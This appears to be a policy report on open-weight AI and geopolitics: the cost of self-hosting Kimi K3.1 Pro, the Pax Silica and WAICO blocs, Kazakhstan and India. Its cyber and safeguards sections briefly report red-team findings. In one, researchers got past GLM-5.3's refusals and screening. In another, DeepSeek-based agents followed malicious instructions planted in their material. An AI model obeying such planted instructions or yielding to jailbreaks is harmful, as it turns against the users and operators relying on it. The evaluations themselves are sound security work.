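
Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can take back a copy that a foreign ministry has downloaded, just as France could not recall its Viking rocket engine drawings from India.

Indian engineers learned how to build engines from those drawings, but they can learn much less from a model's weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Users can adjust the weights with further training, but to make the next model they would need the developer's data and methods and a great deal of compute. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A buyer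 can therefore keep using a model indefinitely but depends on the developer for the next one.

Moonshot charges nothing for the weights, and nobody inspects the data centre where they run. China hopes for influence in return. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised in July to provide AI as an "international public good", at the Shanghai conference where China launched WAICO. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, is free for most commercial uses, but its licence sets extra terms for large public services. A ministry using the model for its own staff would probably not be affected, but a national chatbot might be.

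### What a government needs to run one

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training and has the same 2.8 trillion parameters. The set-ups engineers have published for K3 are therefore a good guide to running K3.1 Pro.

Most of Kimi K3 consists of 896 "experts", or sub-networks. Each token (a word or piece of a word) uses only 16 of them, but the next token may need a different 16, so all 896 have to stay in the chips' fast memory. AMD (2026), the American chip designer, lists K3's files at 1.56 terabytes and fits them on eight of its largest chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia B300s or sixteen older B200s. Eight of Nvidia's newest chips produce 111 tokens a second for a single user, or 331 when a small model drafts the text and K3 checks it.

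Eight chips leave no spare capacity if a server fails. Moonshot recommends at least 64. The cloud company Northflank treats this as advice for a working service, not as a minimum.

Suppose a government wants its own copy. The table assumes that a B300 costs $40,000, that each chip needs 2.3 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that an engineer costs $100,000 a year.

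| | Trial | Working service |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300s | 8 | 64 |
| Cost of chips | $320,000 | $2.56 million |
| Power | 18 kW | 147 kW |
| Electricity per year | $16,000 | $129,000 |
| Engineers | 2, in office hours | 8, round the clock |
| Salaries per year | $200,000 | $800,000 |

Networking and buildings would add to this. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, by the Chinese writer 快刀青衣 (2026), arrives at a similar price for 64 chips, over 17 million yuan. It advises small firms to pay for Moonshot's hosted service instead, which is much cheaper for light use. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the service's price as $10 per million output tokens, so the cost of 64 chips would buy 256 billion. But Moonshot could switch off a hosted service as quickly as Anthropic did, and the government would be sending its questions to Moonshot's servers.

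Almost any state could afford the larger system, though a service for a whole population would need far more chips. Skilled staff may be harder to find. At launch, vLLM's software for K3 worked only as a ready-made package because it relied on unfinished components. vLLM's developers also warn that K3 sometimes calls other software in a format that its tools cannot read, so operators have to test for this and write a fallback.

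The chips are the main remaining dependence. The B300 and AMD's equivalent are both American designs, and Washington decides which countries need a licence to buy them. Huawei offers a Chinese alternative and has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its Ascend 950 systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). ifeng's *SemiAnalysis：Kimi K3将需要更多的GPU、HBM、DRAM和网络* (2026) cites a commentator who points out that Huawei also links these chips in groups of 64. But Huawei has few chips to export, and Malaysia's retreat showed the risk of buying them.

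A government that runs a Chinese model on American chips depends on both countries for improvements, but neither can stop the system overnight. Saudi Arabia is already combining the two. AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that in September Humain, the Saudi company that buys Nvidia chips under an American licence, unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model. The 64 chips needed to run one copy are less than 0.2 per cent of the 35,000 that Washington licensed for Humain in November 2025, so it would be hard to stop a determined buyer from obtaining that many.

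### How far behind the models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He takes an open model's score on an index that puts old and new models on one scale, then finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. These were his results for 3 December 2026:

| | Score | Points behind Fable 5.2 | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
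| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 31 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 45 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore about three months behind. It was 64 days behind on the day Moonshot published its weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a buyer that received nothing new for a year after the release would end up about 14 months behind. That loss would be more gradual than the loss from the June suspension. K3.1 Pro also scores higher than Fable 5, so if the June order had stayed in force, foreign users would have had a downloadable model at least as good within five months.

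Other measures give a similar or larger gap. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months for the length of task that a model can complete, and considers both open and closed models adequate for tasks under eight hours. Moonshot itself reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra.

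*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten when they are secret. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, which probably makes open models look stronger than they are. A three-month estimate of the lag is therefore likely too low for unfamiliar work. American laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models.

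A lag of a few months does little harm to a ministry that wants letters translated or software written, since the older model can still do that work. It matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have a newer model.

### The gap in cyber defence

Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models lag further behind in hacking and defence than on most general measures. The best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

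Even this older level of skill is dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent versions. One of these attacks could read files and steal passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. It cost about $1,000 in computing to build.

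A state that relies on open models gets the ability to find software vulnerabilities at the same time as criminals do. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had access to Claude Mythos Preview from April, about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and used the time to repair their software. Open weights cannot replace that head start, but they let defenders excluded from such programmes search their own systems with the tools that attackers have.

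Chinese developers are also starting to withhold some capabilities from their public releases. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to make the released model less useful to criminals, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the earlier K3. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack, so the cuts also made the model less useful to foreign defenders.

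### Weak safeguards and political slant

Z.ai also delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. The company said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that they still got past the safeguards with simple techniques. Their success rates were 64 to 100 per cent in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this finding, but the weakness is at least plausible because anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

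A government can decide who uses its copy, so it should worry more about outsiders who trick the model. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted in the material the agents were working with. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The evaluator belongs to one side of the rivalry and the models it tested are now old, so these results are weak evidence about K3.1 Pro, but a buyer should test for both problems.

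Political slant matters more in a school tutor or a news summary than in a coding tool. Users can reduce it with further training, if they have the staff. Running the model offline would stop it from sending data to China but would not reveal a fault hidden in the weights, and such a fault might show up only in unusual circumstances.

### Who could stop the next release

Chinese developers could themselves stop releasing weights. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models, but in mid-November 2026 it launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without them (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). If a company gives away its best model, anyone with enough chips can sell access to it, so the company has to earn its money some other way. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on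 economics than on ability.

Beijing could also intervene. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which AsiaOne described in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would treat the main kinds of access differently:

- Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence.
- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or papers, would be exempt.
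- Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure.
- A company that wanted to deploy a restricted model overseas would need permission.

The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

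The draft would not restrict K3.1 Pro and would put little burden on open releases, but its exemptions are less generous than they look. Hosted access would stay free of controls, but the supplier can cut it off at any time. A foreign government would need Beijing's approval to run a private copy of a restricted closed model in its own data centre, which would be much harder to cut off. Even a simplified licence for open releases would let officials refuse permission.

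American pressure works more slowly. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If Washington enforces its chip controls more strictly, Moonshot may find it harder to train its next model. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees raised the issue again in a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

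Although these proposals would not bind foreign governments, a software firm in Bangalore or Kuala Lumpur that sells to American federal contractors might have to give up Chinese models to keep its customers.

### Suppliers outside China

Buyers who fear such pressure have other open models. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4. It has about a trillion parameters, little more than a third as many as K3.1 Pro, but running it still takes an eight-chip server and over a terabyte of chip memory, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral gives European governments a supplier under European law, but they would still depend on American chips.

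Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo solved 65 per cent of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. By Raschka's measure, Ergo trails K3.1 Pro by about three months. A government that wants to stay on good terms with Washington may find that lag acceptable. Washington could not recall Ergo, though it could stop Amazon from publishing a successor.

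The House chairmen also want the United States to build up its own open models. If it does, competition between American and Chinese models will help buyers much as competing reactor offers did in the 1950s. This time governments would not have to bargain, because anyone could download the models.

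## Kazakhstan's membership of both the American and the Chinese AI group

A government can download an open-weight model without permission, but it still needs other governments' goodwill to get advanced chips and large data centres. By mid-2026 the United States led one group of states cooperating on AI, Pax Silica, and China led another, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Kazakhstan, a Central Asian country of about 21 million people that borders Russia and China, joined both groups within three weeks, and American officials soon objected.

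### Pax Silica

The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025. India joined in February 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU at a summit in Washington in June, after which the group had 24 members. Italy joined in July, and *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, gives a total of 25.

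The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and commits its members to very little. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described it as non-binding when Singapore signed. Members say that they intend to:

- cooperate on screening investment for security risks;
- rely less on any single supplier and more on partners with "fair market practices";
- respond to dumping and overcapacity, two common American complaints about China;
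- cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technology;
- build trusted networks and data centres.

In return, they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. The declaration does not mention China. It also has no rule against joining other groups and no procedure for removing a member.

At the June summit, 35 states signed a looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. It favours light regulation, joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and more private investment. Signing it does not make a state a member of Pax Silica. Estonia signed it but became only an observer, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

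Pax Silica members have so far received little that they could not have obtained separately. They can take part in shared investment projects, but ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found that these had not yet produced clear public-private partnerships. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

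Membership does not replace an export licence either. Under the November chip rule, advanced chips going to Singapore, a founding member, still need one. Membership also did not protect any member from the June suspension of Claude Fable 5.

Hosting a Pax Silica project can also be unpopular. In November, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, another member, protested against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

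### WAICO

WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement aims to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance for the benefit of all humanity. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, which coordinates communications among former Soviet states, lists WAICO's functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software.

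The founders include Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. At a briefing in November, a Chinese spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, according to the blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). That total matches the July signatures if China is counted in addition to the first 29 signatories and these eight.

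Two founders of the Non-Aligned Movement have now joined opposite groups, India the American one and Indonesia the Chinese.

WAICO's members have taken on few known duties. Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reports that a draft of the agreement published by Kazakhstan limits cooperation to civilian uses. Kazakhstan's official summary does not mention data sharing, access to compute, procurement or controlled technology, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

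The benefits are just as vague. China has promised training and practical cooperation, mainly for poorer countries, and members can expect a say in standards. But China's legislature ratified the agreement only in November, and the ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running. States can use the Chinese open-weight models that make Beijing's offer attractive without joining WAICO, because the models are available to everyone.

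| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2025, Washington | July 2026, Shanghai |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation set up by agreement |
| Size | 25 members (October 2026) | 38 founding members (November 2026) |
| Main subject | Supply chains, from minerals to data centres | Standards, governance and the technology gap |
| Open to | Partners that Washington trusts | Any state |

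### What Kazakhstan offers

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed both Pax Silica texts in Washington on 25 June 2026. He signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, one day after the public consultation on its draft closed. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke second, after Xi Jinping, at the Shanghai conference on 17 July and said that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence". Kazakhstan describes its foreign policy of keeping practical relations with several rival powers as "multi-vector", which this report calls hedging.

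Kazakhstan's strongest asset is its minerals. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American power reactors that year, second only to Canada. Its Ulba plant makes nuclear fuel material and beryllium, the metal India once traded to France for help with reactor research. Production of some minerals that interest chipmakers is still only planned. A mining company intends to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, and a tungsten project with American support has yet to produce anything.

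Minerals give Kazakhstan leverage because China has used its near-monopolies on them as a weapon in its tariff war with the United States, which badly wants other sources. Kazakhstan also has cheap electricity, while new data centres have become a political problem in the United States.

Kazakhstan's government said in June that it wanted the country to stop being just a supplier of raw materials. It hopes Pax Silica will bring mineral processing, factories, data centres and technology transfer. About half of the country's export income comes from oil.

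### Signed deals and working computers

The largest deal is for a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes its progress. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. Madiyev said the site would hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, with a planned investment of $10 billion. On 2 October the partners signed an initial agreement to build one data centre. Construction has started, and Madiyev plans to switch on 186 megawatts in 2027.

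At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the figure used above for a server running Kimi K3, 186 megawatts would power about 81,000 B300s. That is more than twice as many as Washington licensed for G42 in 2025. Newer Nvidia chips use more power each, so the site could power fewer of them.

Kazakhstan's working AI capacity is much smaller. It has two national supercomputers, both built on Nvidia's older H200 chips. The first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are adapted from open weights that the American company Meta published. Kazakhstan can keep those weights whatever happens.

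China invests more widely. *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, cites local officials who say that Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record 2.8 billion dollars in 2025. This figure is hard to compare with the Firebird deal because it apparently covers money already invested across the whole economy, whereas the 10 billion dollars is a ceiling for one project that has barely begun.

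Neither sum is evidence that Kazakhstan benefited from joining both groups. The Chinese investment came before WAICO existed, and Kazakhstan signed the framework agreements with Firebird before it joined WAICO. The deals show that both powers already wanted something from Kazakhstan. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging", but also that her country was in a "very precarious spot".

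### The draft letter

Washington was more relaxed at first. In January, before WAICO existed, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, was asked about countries such as Kazakhstan that have close ties to China. He said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity" and distinguished minerals from chipmaking.

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The story, carried by ChinaTechNews as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft called the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. An American official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear that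 "you can't have it both ways". The draft did not name China or Kazakhstan, but Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both the American and the Chinese group.

The letter asked members for more than they had signed up to. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the framework is non-binding and that the letter was an attempt to close this gap.

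Nobody has publicly confirmed that the department sent the letter. Reuters saw an undated draft and could not find out when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

In October the department took a similar position in public, telling the Associated Press that Pax Silica could not trust a country that was "substantively engaging" in projects promoting a rival vision for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The draft had ruled out membership of WAICO, but the October wording might let a state keep its seat as long as it does little there. The change may be deliberate, since it lets Washington put pressure on Kazakhstan without expelling it.

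On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The declaration sets up five working groups on subjects including supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security.

### Has Kazakhstan paid a price?

Kazakhstan did not sign in San Francisco, but this is weak evidence that it was being punished for joining WAICO. Fifteen of the 25 members did not sign, including Sweden, Finland, Greece, Norway and the Philippines, none of which is in WAICO. Helberg had called the meeting a founders' retreat, and the signatories were the seven original members and three that had joined before the June summit.

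There is no sign of a penalty elsewhere. Kazakhstan was still one of Pax Silica's 25 members on 22 October, two months after the Reuters report. The group also had 25 members in August, which suggests that none had left over the dispute. Firebird, the main American investor, signed its latest agreement on 2 October, so the threat did not deter it.

Washington could penalise Kazakhstan without expelling it by taking longer over its chip licences, and an outsider could not easily tell this from ordinary delay. The warning may also have kept other states from joining a second group, which would leave no visible evidence either.

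Kazakhstan was apparently still the only state in both Pax Silica and WAICO in early December. RUSI confirmed on 22 October that no other state belonged to both, and the July signatures can account for all 38 founding members that China counted in November. Another state would therefore be in both groups only if a WAICO member had joined Pax Silica since October.

### Open membership and the test of trust

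China lets any state join WAICO and does not ask members to stay out of other groups. It can be this open because membership gives them nothing scarce. China gains a large group that it can present as representing countries the United States has left out, and a leading role in setting standards that may suit Chinese products. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that China has to court third countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a network of allies.

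The Chinese group's member count overstates its success. Russia, Iran and Cuba are under heavy American sanctions and could not have bought the best American chips anyway, so they lost nothing by joining. Kazakhstan's signature matters more to Beijing because Kazakhstan could lose access to those chips.

The United States gains from being selective about Pax Silica's members. If the group is to coordinate export controls, as Washington wants, its members need some confidence that the technology they share will not reach China. Exclusivity also gives countries more to lose by dealing with Beijing, much as it did Malaysia when it considered Huawei chips. But Washington needs some partners for their exports rather than their loyalty. Expelling Kazakhstan would push a major uranium producer closer to China without helping Pax Silica secure its supply chains.

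This protects Kazakhstan only in part, because its leverage is strongest in mining and processing. The Times of Central Asia argues that WAICO membership raises few problems there but more for advanced technology, data and digital infrastructure. The United States can therefore keep buying uranium while restricting chip exports. Kazakhstan could respond to restrictions by threatening to sell its uranium elsewhere, but it would lose American customers and probably the data centres as well.

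Kazakhstan would lose little technology by leaving WAICO, since it could still download Chinese models. The political damage would be greater, because leaving would offend a powerful neighbour and major investor for the sake of American chips that have mostly not arrived. Kazakhstan would probably do best to stay in both groups and do little in WAICO that involves compute or controlled technology. The October statement seems to allow this.

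The data centres at Ekibastuz will test US tolerance of Kazakhstan's dual membership better than any declaration. To stay on schedule, the project needs its chips by 2027, and the United States will presumably have to license them, as it did for the first supercomputer. US officials could then ask for the kind of monitoring they demanded from G42, or ask Kazakhstan to leave WAICO. Kazakhstan has no comparable alternative supplier, because Huawei could not spare that many chips.

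## India's AI policy since 2025

India joined the American AI group in February 2026, while repairing relations with Washington after a bad year. Kazakhstan, which has about 21 million people and a lot of uranium, joined both AI groups. India joined only one, despite having over a billion people, far more engineers and a long record of bargaining with rival suppliers.

### The February bargain

In August 2025 the United States added a 25 per cent tariff to the 25 per cent it already charged on Indian goods, because India was buying Russian oil. Trump suspended the extra tariff on 6 February 2026 and agreed to lower the remaining one to 18 per cent, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *President Trump Lowers IEEPA-Based Tariffs on India* (2026). In return, India agreed to shift its oil purchases to the United States and Venezuela, as The News reported in *Interim trade framework released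 as India, US restart broader bilateral trade talks*.

The Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) contains the other main terms. India said that it would:

- buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, metals and technology over five years;
- remove import licensing rules that delay or limit sales of American computer and communications equipment;
- cooperate with the United States on export controls and investment screening, and against the "non-market policies of third parties", a phrase that usually means China.

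India and the United States also promised to increase trade in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. The United States did not guarantee future supply.

India could already buy AI chips without a licence. In 2018, after India had joined the Missile Technology Control Regime and two other export-control regimes, the United States moved it into the group of countries with the most favourable export treatment. The UAE entered that group only in July 2026 and still needs special exemptions for AI chips. India therefore has easier access than the UAE, without American audits or an investment pledge on the scale of the UAE's $1.4 trillion. This access is a benefit of the settlement that began with the 2005 nuclear agreement.

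On 20 February India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in New Delhi and a bilateral statement called the AI Opportunity Partnership. PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) names S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, as the Indian signatory. The partnership is as loosely worded as the declaration. The two sides "intend to work together" on data centres and access to compute, according to the text in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026).

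The signing took place alongside the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the major international AI summits to be held in a developing country. Modi had co-chaired the previous one in Paris with Macron. In New Delhi, France and India supported opening up AI resources and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Paris Guardian's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026). In the same week, India joined a group that offers its best access to partners Washington trusts.

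### Foreign data centres

Google announced the largest project in October 2025, a one-gigawatt AI data centre at Visakhapatnam, where it plans to invest $15 billion over five years. *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure* (Aryan, 2026) links the easier import rules to India's hopes of becoming a major data-centre hub.

At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip used above for Kimi K3, one gigawatt would power about 435,000 B300s, though Google mostly uses chips of its own design. The site would bring India jobs, construction and electricity sales, but not control of the computing, because Google would own the machines and decide who used them, and Google is subject to American law.

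### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government's own programme is much smaller. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees over five years, a little over $1 billion. Sahdev (2026) reports in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that more than 40 per cent of the budget goes on computing.

The IndiaAI Mission offers Indian start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs at about 65 rupees (under $1) an hour each, compared with a world price of $2.50 to $3. If those GPUs average the computing power of an Nvidia H100, their combined power equals that of the Google-designed chips Broadcom shipped every two days in the third quarter of 2026, some of which were for companies other than Google.

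India may not be using all of its GPUs. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reports that the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August. All 38,000 GPUs running continuously would deliver that in about ten days, though the approved total may leave out the developers of the largest models. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) also suggests that the companies supplying the GPUs expect to have spare capacity.

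The government has chosen 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and 8 for small language models. Two models came out under the IndiaAI Mission in early November (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026). The company Chariot released its Chariot-1 models, also under the mission, on 26 November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

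Some Indian models are very small. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) lists Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B, whose names normally indicate two and five billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. Small models can work well for Indian languages and narrow tasks, but they cannot replace Claude Fable. *Shaastra*, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras's magazine, puts the cost of training one frontier model at more than $1 billion, roughly the mission's entire five-year budget.

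### Staying out of WAICO

India did not sign the WAICO agreement in July. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, suggests that India stayed out because of security concerns and its ties with other powers. It also warns that India could become isolated, because many other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, had joined WAICO, and India was about to host the BRICS summit.

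India had good reasons to refuse to join WAICO. Pakistan was a founding member, and Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought a deadly border clash in 2020, after which India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. India has also lost very little so far, since WAICO's benefits are vague and non-members can use Chinese open-weight models. It could lose more if WAICO's technical standards spread through Asia and Africa, where Indian software firms want to sell.

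### An assurance from Washington

In April 2026 the payment firms Razorpay and Pine Labs and the owner of Paytm were pressing Anthropic for early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own systems (Bloomberg, *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). India had only just gained access when the June order cut it off, according to Chowdhury's *Mythos Blocked* (2026).

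Krishnan raised the matter at the Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". Krishnan called this an understanding, but nobody has published a text, and the promise did not oblige Washington to provide access in the first place. Five days later, Indian officials said the United States was still working out its approvals and wanted restrictions in place before models spread widely (*US-India AI Talks*, 2026). On 3 July India was still negotiating to use Project Glasswing to test its critical digital systems, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

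India had a firmer promise than this in the 1963 Tarapur agreement, a 30-year contract for American nuclear fuel, but the US Congress overrode it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. In the 2008 nuclear deal, India obtained American support for a fuel reserve in case supply was cut off. India cannot stockpile access to a hosted model. The nearest equivalent would be a written guarantee of notice before access ends, long enough for a bank or hospital to move to another model.

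### Build a model or use the market

The June suspension intensified an argument in India over sovereign AI that had been fairly quiet while American models were easy to buy. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, called technology "the ultimate weapon" and declared globalisation dead. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament who leads the ruling party's youth wing, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability" (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). Pratyush Kumar, chief executive of Sarvam, a start-up building Indian models with the mission's support, warned against confusing access with ownership (Business Today, *Don't confuse access with ownership*, 2026). His distinction is sound, though his company would gain from more public money.

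The investor T. V. Mohandas Pai asked the government for 50,000 crore rupees, about $5 billion, for AI and other advanced technology (Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes an annual fund of that size, which would be about 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's yearly budget.

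Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata, want India to concentrate on AI applications, according to Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*. The entrepreneur Paras Chopra (2026) supports Indian models but cautions that matching Fable is "a compute and funding game". He estimated India's total computing power at 50,000 to 100,000 H100s.

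Rohit Yadav, who teaches at a Mumbai business school, makes the fullest case for using the size of India's market instead. In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) argues that India cannot match the frontier soon because it has too little compute and no domestic chip industry, and that trying would take money from its strengths. India is the largest market for AI users and developers outside the United States and China. He cites a report that 41 per cent of Indian workers use AI almost daily, compared with 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States. He argues that no AI company can ignore such a market, which gives India the bargaining power to buy from several companies and countries, as he recommends.

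Yadav is right about the companies. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and Anthropic has opened an office in Bengaluru and collected better training data in ten Indian languages. IBM could leave India in 1978 because its business there was very small, but Anthropic would find leaving much harder.

But the June order came from the US Commerce Department, which does not depend on Indian customers. The order cut off India, Anthropic's second-largest market, along with all the others. India's leverage over Anthropic helps only if Anthropic can persuade the US government to change its decision.

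India's market is also much smaller by value than by number of users. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* cites estimates from India's competition regulator that put the Indian AI market at $7.84 billion in 2025 and the world market at $244 billion. India's share is 3.2 per cent, and it is forecast to be the same in 2031. India would have to be able to close its market to use it as a threat. In February it promised to remove import licensing barriers and to discuss obstacles to digital trade, so it has offered to give up some of the tools it would need to do that.

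The plan for a home-built frontier model has bigger problems. If India spent the entire $5 billion on B300s, it would get 125,000 chips a year, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output. It would still need engineers, electricity and data, and it would be buying the chips from the United States, the country it wanted to depend on less. The United States could block exports of the chips needed for the next Indian model, though it could not switch off a finished one.

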